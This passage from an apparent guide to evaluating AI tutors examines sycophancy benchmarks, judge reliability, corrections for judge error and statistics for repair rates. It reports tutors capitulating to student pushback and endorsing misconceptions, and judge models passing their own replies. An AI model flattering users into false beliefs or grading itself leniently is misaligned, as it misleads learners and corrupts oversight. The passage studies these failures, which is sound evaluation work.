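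Some of the 14% may not be capitulation, because the tutor's first reply was not scored. A tutor that accepted the misconception in its first reply and repeated it in its second would also count as a failure, although it had no correct judgement to give up. Testers who reuse the benchmark should score both replies and keep only the conversations in which the first was correct. Adding a version with no pressure in the student's second message would show how much the pressure contributes.

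### How the judges shaped the result

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also the judges, and each scored every final reply, including its own. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own 2,263 replies and 5.3% of Claude's. Claude flagged 14.1% of GPT-5.2's replies and 13.9% of its own. If GPT-5.2 had been the only judge, it would have looked like a flawless tutor, whereas Claude's scores alone would have shown almost no difference between the two.

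Kasneci and Kasneci conclude that the judges differed mainly in how much reassurance and hedging they would tolerate. GPT-5.2 was far more lenient than Claude even when judging Claude's replies. Favouritism could still have added to the difference.

The judges disagreed on 530 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci discussed these and ruled that 520 were capitulation. They also audited a random sample of replies on which the judges had agreed. Both judges had passed all 98 usable replies in that sample, and Kasneci and Kasneci changed 10 of them to capitulation. Their decisions therefore account for 530 (520 plus 10) of the 639 failures in the final count, or 83%. They had also written the definition they were applying, and they settled each label together, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently agree.

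The audit suggests the 14% failure rate is too low. Both judges had passed about 3,800 further replies that nobody checked. If 10 in 98 of those also failed, there would be roughly 390 more failures, and the rate would rise to about 23%. This assumes that the audited replies were typical of the unaudited ones and that Kasneci and Kasneci labelled them correctly. Sampling error alone could put the rate anywhere from about 19% to 29%. The next section explains how to correct a score for judge error.

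### What a stubborn tutor would score

The student in EduFrameTrap is always wrong, so a tutor that never changed its position would pass every conversation in which its first reply was correct. The benchmark therefore measures only the second term of the discrimination formula, which is how often the tutor gives in. A tutor that gives in 14% of the time would have a discrimination of 0.86 if it fixes all of its own mistakes when a student points them out, or −0.14 if it fixes none.

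A tester could build the missing half from the same material by swapping the roles, so that the tutor's first message contains the misconception and the student defends the correct account: "My notes say that 3 and −3 both work. Are you sure that's wrong?" If both halves used the same phrases, a tutor that simply accepts what the student's notes say would score 0.

### Is giving in always a fault?

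Kasneci and Kasneci consider three objections to their view that a tutor commits a safety failure when it capitulates. The first is that polite agreement is an ordinary quality problem, which developers can fix with better prompts and measure with existing tests of factual accuracy. The second is that tutors should sometimes defer to the teacher's choice of notation and conventions, because contradicting it may confuse the student. The third is that blunt correction can discourage students and even harm their performance, so a tutor may have good reasons to soften it.

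They reply that a tutor can be warm, cautious or deferential and still pass their test. It fails only if, after the student pushes back, it endorses the misconception or makes the correction much less clear. They call such failures a safety matter because students trust tutors and rarely check what tutors tell them, so a false belief could last.

The reply handles tact and deference well in principle, but somebody still has to decide when a softened correction has become too vague, and the judges disagreed about this. In one conversation, a student's notes said that a minimum wage has no effect on employment, and GPT-5.2 told her that this was therefore correct for her course. When GPT-5.2 acted as a judge, it passed the answer as pragmatic, while Claude and the authors failed it. The answer key is also less certain here than in algebra, because economists still disagree about how minimum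 wages affect employment. A tutor could avoid the conflict by explaining what the standard model predicts and suggesting that she ask her teacher which answer the course expects.

Whether capitulation counts as a safety problem depends on how much lasting harm it does, which Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge they haven't measured. The test for capitulation would be the same whether or not it is called a safety problem.

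### Does pressure build up over a conversation?

In EduFrameTrap, the student pushes back only once. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of five to eight turns and reported that "pedagogical harm" rose from an average of 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in the longer conversations. These two figures don't show that tutors give in when students keep pushing.

In this study, published in March 2026, pedagogical harm is one of 11 categories of risk. It covers encouraging too much trust in the AI, taking decisions away from the learner, and fostering emotional attachment. A tutor can do all of these even if it judges the student's work correctly every time. The students also put pressure on the tutor in ways other than disagreeing with it. In the sample conversation, a student who never disputes anything starts by saying she is confused about a word problem and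 ends by begging the tutor to solve it for her.

Nor do the two figures measure the same thing as each other. The single exchanges and the long conversations used different sets of student messages, and Hazra and colleagues wrote the long ones to escalate towards the harm in question. The instructions to the judging models differed too. Most importantly, a long conversation counted as harmful if the tutor failed at any point in it, which gives the tutor more chances to fail. If every reply had the same independent 17.7% chance of harm, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply would be

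1 − (1 − 0.177)⁵ = 62% for five turns, and 1 − (1 − 0.177)⁸ = 79% for eight

So most of the rise could come from counting, even if the tutors behaved no worse as the conversation went on. The effect of counting is probably smaller than that, because failures within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. Readers can't separate this effect from a real decline using the published averages.

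Informational harm, which covers false or misleading content, moved the opposite way, falling from 60.5% to 11.9%. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped the models stay accurate. But under the same simple assumption, the rate per reply would have had to fall from about 60% to about 2%. A drop that large makes it more likely that the two sets of questions, or the ways of judging them, weren't comparable.

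To test whether repeated pressure makes a tutor more likely to abandon a correct judgement, a tester should score every reply in the conversation and record the turn at which the tutor first does so. Matching conversations of the same length but without pressure would show how often tutors abandon correct judgements anyway.

### Newer models

The tutors in EduFrameTrap are at least a generation behind current models. *TrussTutor-Bench*, the statics benchmark from October 2026, also tested how its thirteen newer models respond to pressure from a student. The student has solved a problem correctly but insists that she must be wrong, because her friends, her professor and the answer key all have a different result. She asks the tutor to find her mistake and not to tell her that the work looks right, so the tutor has to disagree with her to defend her solution.

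Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work in 98.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 46.5%. Some failures came from models that couldn't solve the problem themselves, so a fairer measure uses only the problems each model had solved in a separate run. On those, the share of correct solutions that the models rejected ranged from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems, the second-best result, but confirmed correct work only 78% of the time.

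The best current models can therefore resist this kind of pressure almost completely, at least on problems with a standard method and a definite answer. It is less clear why the weaker models failed. The benchmark never asked a neutral question about correct work, so these models may have rejected some of it even without pressure. A professor and an answer key that both disagree would also be real evidence of a mistake if the student had reported them accurately, and the models had to give a verdict without being able to ask for the key.

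This test pressured the tutor only when the student's work was correct, so, like EduFrameTrap, it covers just one side of the paired design. Two more runs would make the results much easier to interpret. One would present the same correct solutions with the plain question "Is my work correct?", and the other would attach the same insistent message to solutions that are wrong.

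## Choosing who or what scores the tutor

All of the tests so far need a judge to decide what the tutor's message meant. If the algebra tutor writes "Have another look at your bracket", the judge has to decide whether the tutor found the student's mistake, because the message doesn't mention one. The judge can be a human expert, a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples to do this one job) or a general language model with written instructions.

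| Judge | Cost | Consistency | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Paid time for every message | Experts differ on borderline messages | A good overall impression can raise every rating |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples first, then almost nothing | The same text gets the same label | Misreads polite hints and overuses the most common label |
| Language model | A small fee for each message | Verdicts change with the model and its instructions | Too lenient, sometimes towards its own replies |

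### Where experts disagree

Researchers usually measure the other two kinds of judge against experts, but expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. The non-profit research institute Ai2 had 27 teachers annotate just over 1,500 key moments for TutorMoments, a collection of 462 transcripts of real mathematics tutoring. Comparing several tutors on a thousand items each would take far more judgements than that.

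Experts also disagree with each other. In *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task*, Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) report that six researchers labelled the same 83 tutor replies and reached a kappa of 0.64 before discussing their differences.

Some of the agreed labels are debatable too. In one of their dialogues, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The student first thinks this means that each person gets as many cookies as brownies. When the tutor asks her to divide each dessert separately, she correctly gets 6, 9 and 3, but worries that the numbers aren't equal. GPT-4 told her that her answers were correct and explained what the question meant. The annotators marked its reply "no" for identifying the mistake, but marked "yes" for another model's reply that mentioned "a misunderstanding in the question".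 An automatic judge that disagreed with them here wouldn't clearly be wrong.

Experts may also let one quality of a message affect how they rate the others. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; formerly titled *Dean of LLM Tutors*) compared how people and a language model rated feedback on 16 points. The people's ratings on different points tended to rise and fall together, while the model's were almost unrelated. This may be because good feedback is good in several ways, but it is still sensible to have experts judge accuracy before they rate tone.

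An expert's judgment can also depend on whether they talk to the tutor themselves or read someone else's conversation with it. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025), educators played students and talked to two unnamed models. These educators found Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals, but other experts who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini.

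### The BEA 2025 shared task

Over 50 teams entered this competition to build systems that judge tutor replies. Kochmar and colleagues gave them 2,476 labelled replies from an extended version of MRBench, then tested their systems on 1,547 new ones. For each reply, the systems answered four questions with "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The main measure was macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

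| Did the tutor... | Accuracy of always giving the most common label | Its macro F1 | Best accuracy | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identify the mistake? | 73.6% | 28.3% | 88.0% | 71.8% |
| locate it? | 58.1% | 24.5% | 76.8% | 59.8% |
| give useful guidance? | 53.1% | 23.1% | 70.5% | 58.3% |
| make the next step clear? | 49.2% | 22.0% | 75.6% | 70.9% |

For mistake identification, a program that always answered "yes", the most common label, would be right 73.6% of the time. Its F1 would be 85% for "yes" and 0 for each of the other labels, giving a macro F1 (the average across labels) of 28.3%. The best accuracy of 88.0% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and the winning system's macro F1 of 71.8% shows that even it had trouble with the rarer labels.

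Much of this trouble came from the label "to some extent". When Kochmar and colleagues merged it with "yes", the best macro F1 rose to 91.9% for identification, 84.0% for location and 78.6% for guidance. So automatic judges were fairly good at telling whether a tutor had noticed a mistake, but less reliable at telling whether it had located it correctly or given useful help.

### How polite wording misleads a classifier

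*BD at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Rohan, Apan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came fifth for mistake identification, with a macro F1 of 71.1%. It combined the votes of ten small classifiers, which took a few hours to train on one graphics processor and labelled the whole test set in under a minute.

On the development data, the system recognised 95% of the "yes" replies, 74% of the "no" replies and 35% of the "to some extent" replies. A tester who used it to look for failures would miss about a quarter of the cases in which the tutor overlooked the mistake. Rohan and colleagues give examples of what confused it:

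| Tutor's words | Human label | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you check the multiplication again?" | Yes | To some extent |
| "Maybe revisit the earlier step?" | Yes | To some extent |
| "You're close, just verify your subtraction." | To some extent | Yes |
| "Let's try another one." | No | Yes |

The classifier sometimes labelled a polite hint as if the tutor had noticed nothing. It also mistook some encouragement for finding an error, as when a tutor says "Let's double-check that" to encourage a student who is right.

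MRBench has no dialogues in which the student is simply right, so a classifier trained on it has had almost no training on such cases. Testers should check the classifier on some of these cases before using it to measure over-rejection.

Any judge needs the student's work and the reference key as well as the tutor's message. If the tutor asks, "Can you check the multiplication again?", even a judge with better language understanding can't tell from the message alone whether the tutor has found the error or questioned a correct step.

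A tester can avoid part of the difficulty by asking the tutor to state privately, with each message, whether the student's work is right and, if not, which step is wrong. A simple program can compare these verdicts with the answer key. But they measure only what the tutor detected, and the student may not learn any of it from the message. Asking for a verdict could also change how well the tutor performs.

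### Later judges

*AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, December 2025) compared a new classifier with two language-model judges on the shared task's test replies. One judge, Prometheus 2, is an open model built to evaluate other models. The table shows macro F1 for each.

| Judge | Identification | Location | Guidance | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITutor-EvalKit's classifier | 66% | 55% | 54% | 65% |
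| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% | 61% | 55% |
| Prometheus 2 | 48% | 42% | 32% | 43% |

The classifier was better at identification and the next step, perhaps because the tutor's wording often reveals these. GPT-5 was better at location and guidance, where the judge has to follow the mathematics. On identification, GPT-5's accuracy was only 67%, lower than a program that always answers "yes", although GPT-5's macro F1 was almost twice the program's.

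The classifier is small enough to run with little compute. One of the shared task's top entries was 144 times as large but scored less than five points higher on average. The classifier's main fault is that it tends to label replies "yes" when people chose "to some extent" or "no". This inflates weak tutors' scores most, because more of their replies should get a lower label.

Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues report a higher score for identification in *GRADE* (May 2026). They tried 120 combinations of open models, training methods and data, and the best reached a macro F1 of 77%. This doesn't mean it beat the shared task's winner, because they scored it on part of the development data, not on the test replies. The pool for these items also included nearly 200 synthetic replies, some of which probably ended up in the evaluation. Location remained difficult, and their best trained model scored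 53%. They cite 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which another team prompted with examples but didn't train.

In one experiment, training and running Qwen3-14B as a judge with its reasoning mode on cut its score for identification from 72% to 22%, because it started solving the student's problem instead of labelling the tutor's reply. Adding synthetic training examples fixed this. Testers should count a judge's unusable outputs separately so that they don't blame the tutor for the judge's failures.

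Qian and colleagues provide evidence from outside mathematics. They tested automatic reviewers on feedback about synthetic computer science assignments, which language models had modelled on real coursework. After training on 100 messages labelled by people, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 79.8% of the time. Human coders averaged 78.3% on a separate set of 16 messages, so the reviewer seems to match people. The kappa values tell a different story:

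| Judge | All labels | Content quality | Educational effectiveness | False or contradictory statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| o3-pro with examples in its prompt | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Human coders (average) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

GPT-4.1's overall kappa is higher than its kappa for any of the three groups. This can happen when researchers pool questions that have different usual answers. For example, the usual answer is yes when the question is whether feedback is clear, but no when the question is whether it contains false statements. A judge that gave the usual answers without reading the feedback would still show agreement beyond chance in the pooled kappa.

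The last column matters most for a test of accuracy, and both automatic judges score well below the human coders there. Even o3-pro's 0.43 may be too high, because the coders could consult o3-pro's labels when deciding whether a message contained a false statement.

### Khan Academy's benchmark under two judges

Miller and DiCerbo created the Conversation-Based Math Tutoring Accuracy dataset (CoMTA), Khan Academy's benchmark for whether tutors catch students' wrong answers and accept their right ones. The licence in Khan Academy's *tutoring-accuracy-dataset* (2024) forbids training models on the dataset.

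Khan Academy's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* reports that Khanmigo was much better at catching mistakes on the benchmark than GPT-4o on its own. The benchmark also revealed Khanmigo's most common errors, which the developers then worked on. In a separate manual review of student conversations, Khanmigo was more accurate when it had human-written steps, hints and solutions before it evaluated an answer.

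In 2025, the LearnLM Team ran the benchmark on five models:

| Tutor | Overall accuracy | On right answers | On wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4% | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.8% | 89.7% | 80.7% |
| o3 | 83.0% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 79.6% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 87.7% | 66.3% |

Gemini came first because it accepted more right answers, while Claude caught slightly more wrong ones. Even these two accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers. Judging by the percentages, about 56% of the student answers were right, so a tutor that approved everything would score about 56%.

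In the original benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the tutor had responded correctly. The LearnLM Team replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also ranked first as a tutor. Scores from before and after this change aren't comparable, because each score depends on the judge as well as the tutor.

Suppose a tutor gets 15% of items wrong. A judge that catches 90% of these failures and wrongly fails 5% of the good replies would give a failure rate of about 18%. A judge that catches 80% and wrongly fails 1% would give about 13%. Switching from the first judge to the second would make the tutor seem five points better, even if it hadn't changed. Connecting the old and new scores would require running both judges on the same replies, and the LearnLM Team doesn't report doing this.

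A judge from the same company as the tutor may also prefer the tutor's familiar style, or misunderstand a problem in the same way and approve the tutor's error. GPT-5.2, for example, passed every one of its own replies in EduFrameTrap. Nobody has shown that Gemini favoured itself when judging here, but slight leniency could account for its 1.6-point lead over Claude.

Hiding the tutors' names may not prevent favouritism, because models' styles are clearly recognisable. The BEA shared task also asked teams to work out which of nine tutors had written each reply, and the best system achieved a macro F1 of 97%, although it could compare the replies to a dialogue and use the fact that each tutor had written only one. It is safer to use judges from at least two companies and have people check a sample of their verdicts.

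### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge is wrong, she can correct the failure rate it reports. She needs a sample of messages that people have labelled, from which she calculates two figures:

- Sensitivity = real failures that the judge marks as failures / all real failures
- Specificity = good messages that the judge passes / all good messages

The judge's failure count includes the real failures it caught and the good messages it wrongly failed, so

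observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and it marks 25% of a tutor's messages as failures. The true failure rate is (0.25 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. In 1,000 messages there are about 67 real failures, and the judge correctly marks 63 of them. It also wrongly marks 187 of the 933 good messages as failures, so three-quarters of the messages it marks are actually good.

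A lenient judge has the opposite effect. Rohan and colleagues' published counts for location show this if we count anything short of a clear "yes" as a failure. People found failures in 972 of the 2,476 development replies (39%), but the classifier gave 527 of those 972 a "yes" and so reported a failure rate of only 20%. Its specificity was 0.96, but its sensitivity was only 0.46. Applying the formula to these figures is guaranteed to give 39%, because the error rates come from the same replies. A tester has to assume that the error rates also hold for new replies.

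### When the correction fails

When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the tester estimated the 0.80 from only 100 good messages, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.87, and the corrected failure rate in the example could be from 0% to about 14%. With 1,000 good messages, the corrected failure rate could be from about 3% to 10%.

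The formula can also give a negative rate, as it would in this example if the specificity were below 0.75. A negative rate means that the estimates are too imprecise or that the judge's error rates don't apply to these messages. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. The judge then fails good and bad messages equally often, so its verdicts carry no information.

A more common problem is that a judge's error rates differ from tutor to tutor. Kochmar and colleagues found that the teams' systems disagreed with the human labels on 18% of the replies by Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 37% of those by expert human tutors, and 42% of those by Llama-3.1-8B.

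Suppose the judge reports a 25% failure rate for two tutors, again with a sensitivity of 0.95. If its specificity is 0.80 for a tutor that gives subtle hints and 0.90 for one that states errors plainly, their true failure rates are 6.7% and 17.6%. Applying the same correction to both would make them look equally good. The judge's error rates can also change with the subject, the students' age or an update to the judge. Any mistakes in the human labels carry over into the correction.

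The tester can avoid borrowing error rates by checking messages from the tutor she is testing. In the example, she would read all 250 messages that the judge failed and find 63 real failures. She would then read a random 150 of the 750 that it passed. If one of these is a failure, she can expect about 5 among the 750, for a total of 68 failures in 1,000, or 6.8%. This estimate is uncertain because, with one failure in 150, the true failure rate among the passed messages could be almost 4%, which would raise the total to about 9%. She can narrow this range by reading more of the passed messages.

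In a revision test, the judge should score a message only once if the tutor leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, a judge that gives different verdicts on the same text will make it look as if the tutor improved or worsened a message it never changed.

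## Comparing tutors that make different numbers of errors

The repair rate is the share of a tutor's wrong messages that it later corrects, so it measures each tutor on a different set of errors. A better tutor makes fewer errors, but the ones it still makes may be harder to fix, which would lower its repair rate. A school that chooses the tutor with the higher repair rate could therefore end up with the worse tutor.

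In the review tests, Tutor A wrote 200 wrong messages in 1,000 and repaired 120 of them. Suppose 160 of the wrong messages were slips, such as a multiplication error, and 40 were misconceptions, in which the tutor misunderstood the mathematics or the student's method. Tutor B responds to the same 1,000 pieces of student work and also makes 40 misconception errors, but only 10 slips. When a tester asks them to check, both tutors repair 70% of their slips and 20% of their misconceptions.

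| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Slips repaired | 112 of 160 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Misconceptions repaired | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Repair rate | 120 of 200 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Correct messages spoiled | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 10 of 950 (1.1%) |
| Wrong after review | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) |

A's overall repair rate is twice B's, although the two repair each kind of error equally well. The difference comes entirely from the mix of errors, because slips make up 80% of A's errors and 20% of B's. B could even be better at repairing both kinds and still have a lower overall rate. If it repaired 80% of its slips and 25% of its misconceptions, its overall rate would be only 36%.

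B leaves students with about half as many wrong messages as A because fewer of its first messages were wrong. Review reduced A's errors by 112 and B's by only 5, since it corrected 15 of B's wrong messages but made 10 correct ones wrong. The school should therefore choose B, and B's developer should ask whether 5 fewer wrong messages per 1,000 justify the extra replies.

Such a small net gain is realistic even for recent models. In *SIRIS* (2026), a test of whether models can tell when a simulator's errors matter, GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 of its choices on review and changed 15 from right to wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 and changed 10 from right to wrong.

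### Do stronger models leave harder errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports this pattern in general models and calls it the "accuracy-correction paradox". Li gave three older models 500 of the harder word problems from a grade-school set, kept the solutions with wrong answers, and asked each model to verify and correct its own.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
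|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions repaired | 5 of 30 (17%) | 45 of 168 (27%) | 43 of 148 (29%) |
| 95% interval for the repair rate | 6–35% | 20–34% | 22–37% |
| Calculation errors, as a share of all errors | 22% | 62% | 37% |

The most accurate model had the lowest repair rate. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which a second look is less likely to fix.

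The evidence for this explanation is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and three more repairs would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The models also labelled their own error types, so a model that misread a problem might also have mislabelled the resulting error. And Claude repaired slightly more than GPT-3.5 even though far fewer of its errors were calculation errors, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

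The gap was much clearer when Li let the models check and re-solve problems up to three times. GPT-3.5 then repaired 68% of its errors and Claude 61%, but DeepSeek only 20%. Some of these repairs may have been lucky new attempts, since Claude had recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong. Li also gave the models only wrong solutions to review, so they could not lose marks for changing initially correct ones.

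Stronger models don't always have lower repair rates. In the study by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview initially answered far more of the hard reasoning questions correctly than Claude Haiku 4.5, and it also repaired a slightly larger share of its errors (25% against 20%). A tester therefore has to check whether a better tutor's errors are harder to repair.

A tutor that makes fewer errors has more correct messages that it could make wrong when it reviews them. *MatSciBench* (2025) had five models without a reasoning mode review their answers to materials science questions. The models corrected 233 wrong answers but made 342 right ones wrong. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, where more answers had been right before the review. In about 70% of the answers made wrong, the model had objected to something correct.

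### Giving every tutor the same errors

The most direct solution is to plant the same wrong messages in every tutor's earlier turn. With 100 slips and 100 misconceptions, Tutors A and B would each repair 90 of the 200, which would show that they are equally skilled. The tester can also compare the tutors message by message. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it removes the noise caused by some items being harder than others.

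But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested automatic checks that show or withhold each answer from a system that answers questions from a database. When Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, the checks withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error. The checks withheld only 44% of the wrong answers that the system had produced itself. They also withheld 36% of its correct answers, so they hardly distinguished right from wrong on real output.

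Tsui's data suggest the same. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the errors planted in word problems when they appeared in a user's message. It corrected 12% of the errors it had made and missed itself in another collection of mathematics problems, even with the olympiad-level problems left out. Keeping only missed errors makes the second set harder, but the errors left in a tutor's feedback are also ones the tutor has missed.

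The gap may exist partly because invented errors are too tidy. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, annotators found model-written bugs more plausible than real students' bugs, apparently because each looked like a single textbook misconception. Real bugs were more varied and harder to classify.

Testers can provoke errors that are closer to natural ones, for example by giving the tutor untidy handwriting or half-finished working. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for false statements by models, classes such errors as "semi-natural". Testers can also pool the wrong messages from all the tutors and have every tutor review the whole pool. In the example, 200 of the 250 messages would come from Tutor A, so the test would mostly measure how well the tutors catch the kinds of errors A makes.

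### Reporting repairs by type of error

Separate repair rates for slips and misconceptions would also show that Tutors A and B repair errors equally well. The tester can then calculate each tutor's repair rate on the same mix of errors. With half slips and half misconceptions, both would repair 45% of the errors.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, tested how much it helps to measure these rates separately for each level of difficulty. He had the model Mistral solve arithmetic problems again after reading another model's solution, and measured how often this corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. He then used these rates to predict Mistral's accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of difficulty, predictions from the overall rates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When the new problems all came from one level of difficulty, the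 average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

The breakdown helps only if the categories differ in difficulty. When Reitich sorted ordinary word problems by features such as length, the rates differed very little between groups. The label "misconception" can also cover both a confused sign and a complete misunderstanding of the student's method. If B's 40 misconceptions are worse than A's, B's 20% is the better result, but the table can't show this. Someone other than the tutor should therefore assign the categories, without knowing which tutor wrote the message or whether it was repaired.

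The remaining error rate needs no categories and covers the same student work for both tutors. But it depends on the quality of both the first messages and the review, so testers should report it beside the repair rate and the error rate before review.

### How much 15 out of 50 can tell us

Tutor B's repair rate rests on only 50 wrong messages. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual margin of error is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For a share p of n messages, its 95% limits are

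(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For tutor B, with p = 0.3 and n = 50, the interval runs from 19% to 44%. Tutor A corrected 120 of its 200 wrong messages, which gives an interval from 53% to 67%. Breaking the results down by error type widens the intervals because each type has fewer messages. B repaired 7 of its 10 slips, for example, which is compatible with a true rate between 40% and 89%. To reduce the margin on B's overall rate to about 5 points either way, a tester would need about 320 wrong messages, and B would have to write about 6,500 messages to produce that many.

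These calculations assume that the messages are independent. If a tutor misreads a student's method in its first message, it may repeat the mistake in the next four, and then repair all five or none. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of messages to an effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of wrong messages per conversation, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of messages in the same conversation are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If B's 50 wrong messages came from 10 conversations, five from each, and ρ were 0.5, they would provide only about as much information as 17 independent messages. The interval would widen to roughly 14% to 54%.

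Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once he allowed for the grouping. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for such grouping by resampling whole groups. For a tutor, that means drawing conversations at random with replacement, calculating the repair rate, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. If the same student appears in several conversations, the tester should draw students instead.

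Results also vary between runs of the same model on the same work. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had a model mark 435 exam papers four times. The average mark hardly changed, but a student got the same total in only 67.5% of comparisons between two runs. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, doesn't fully solve this. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marked 60 essay scripts six times at temperature zero, and no script got the same total every time. By contrast, about nine in ten marks on structured questions were identical.

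A tutor that responds to the same student work twice will make some different errors each time, so each review will start from a different set of errors. Testers should repeat both the tutor's first messages and its review of them, and report every run. Five runs on 1,000 pieces of student work give a steadier average than one run, but they aren't 5,000 independent tests.

### What else a score depends on

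A tutor's score depends on the whole setup, including the prompt, the answer key, any tools, the model version and how much of the conversation the tutor sees. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested how well five small models found student mistakes with and without the earlier conversation. On two collections containing only wrong answers, including the conversation raised every model's F1. On a collection that also contained correct answers, it lowered every model's F1, because the models called 80% of the work incorrect with the conversation, up from 56% without it.

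The scoring rule made an even larger difference. Lee and colleagues tested whether a simulated student could solve a new problem after tutoring. The success rate was 42% when the answer had to match the key exactly, and 81% when a language model scored the same conversations and also gave credit for correct reasoning.

Giving tutors an answer key can change which one ranks first. In the study by Srivatsa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B-Math was slightly better than Llama 3 70B at locating errors in grade-school problems without a reference solution, but about 19 points worse when both had one. The key can also mislead a tutor. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes feedback that rejected a student's answer on a statistics exam and gave 30 cents as the correct figure. The answer key used cents, but the question didn't specify a unit.

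Extra material from a tool or a second model carries a similar risk. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already worked. The model broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material written by another model. The test included no faulty programs, which the extra material might have helped fix.

Developers also update the underlying model, sometimes without changing the tutor's name. A tester can check whether an update matters by running the old and new versions on the same items and comparing the results item by item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful control by first comparing two runs of the same version. If two runs of the old version differ by three points, a three-point change after an update is not evidence that the update had an effect.

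A larger test doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty. If a tutor's score depends on how the prompt is worded, testing it on 10,000 items with one wording gives a very precise score for that wording but doesn't show how it would score with others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about prompts, judges and temperature, and shows in simulations that ordinary intervals become more misleading as the number of items grows.

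### What to ask a developer for

Kamoi and colleagues drew up a checklist for research on self-correction. It requires a strong first prompt and a review without access to the correct answers, and it recommends measuring error detection directly. A buyer or reviewer of an AI tutor needs those details and a few more:

| Ask for | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date and full prompts for both the first message and the review | The score may describe a different tutor from the one on sale |
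| Answer keys, tools and earlier conversation available at each stage | The tutor may have had help in the test that it won't have in class |
| Source of the student work, and how much of it was wrong | Precision may be much lower in another class |
| Counts of messages repaired, left wrong, spoiled and left correct | A high repair rate may hide many spoiled messages |
| Repairs by type of error, with counts and who assigned the types | A tutor may look good because its errors were easy |
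| Separate results for planted and natural errors | Success on planted errors may not carry over |
| Number of students, conversations and runs, with intervals that allow for grouping | A difference between tutors may be chance |
| Who or what judged the messages, by what rule, and how often it was wrong | A lenient judge or rule may account for the score |

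## Finding out whether wrong feedback harms learning

Two tutors with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each sends the algebra student one wrong message. The first tells her that 3 × 4 = 14, and she notices the slip and ignores it. The second approves her incorrect line 3x − 4 = 18, and she multiplies out brackets the same wrong way for the rest of the week.

A wrong message harms learning only if the student believes it or acts on it and no correction reaches her in time. To measure the harm, researchers must have real learners take a test without the tutor, which puts such studies on the fourth level of the ladder of evidence or higher. The few that exist seem at first to contradict each other.

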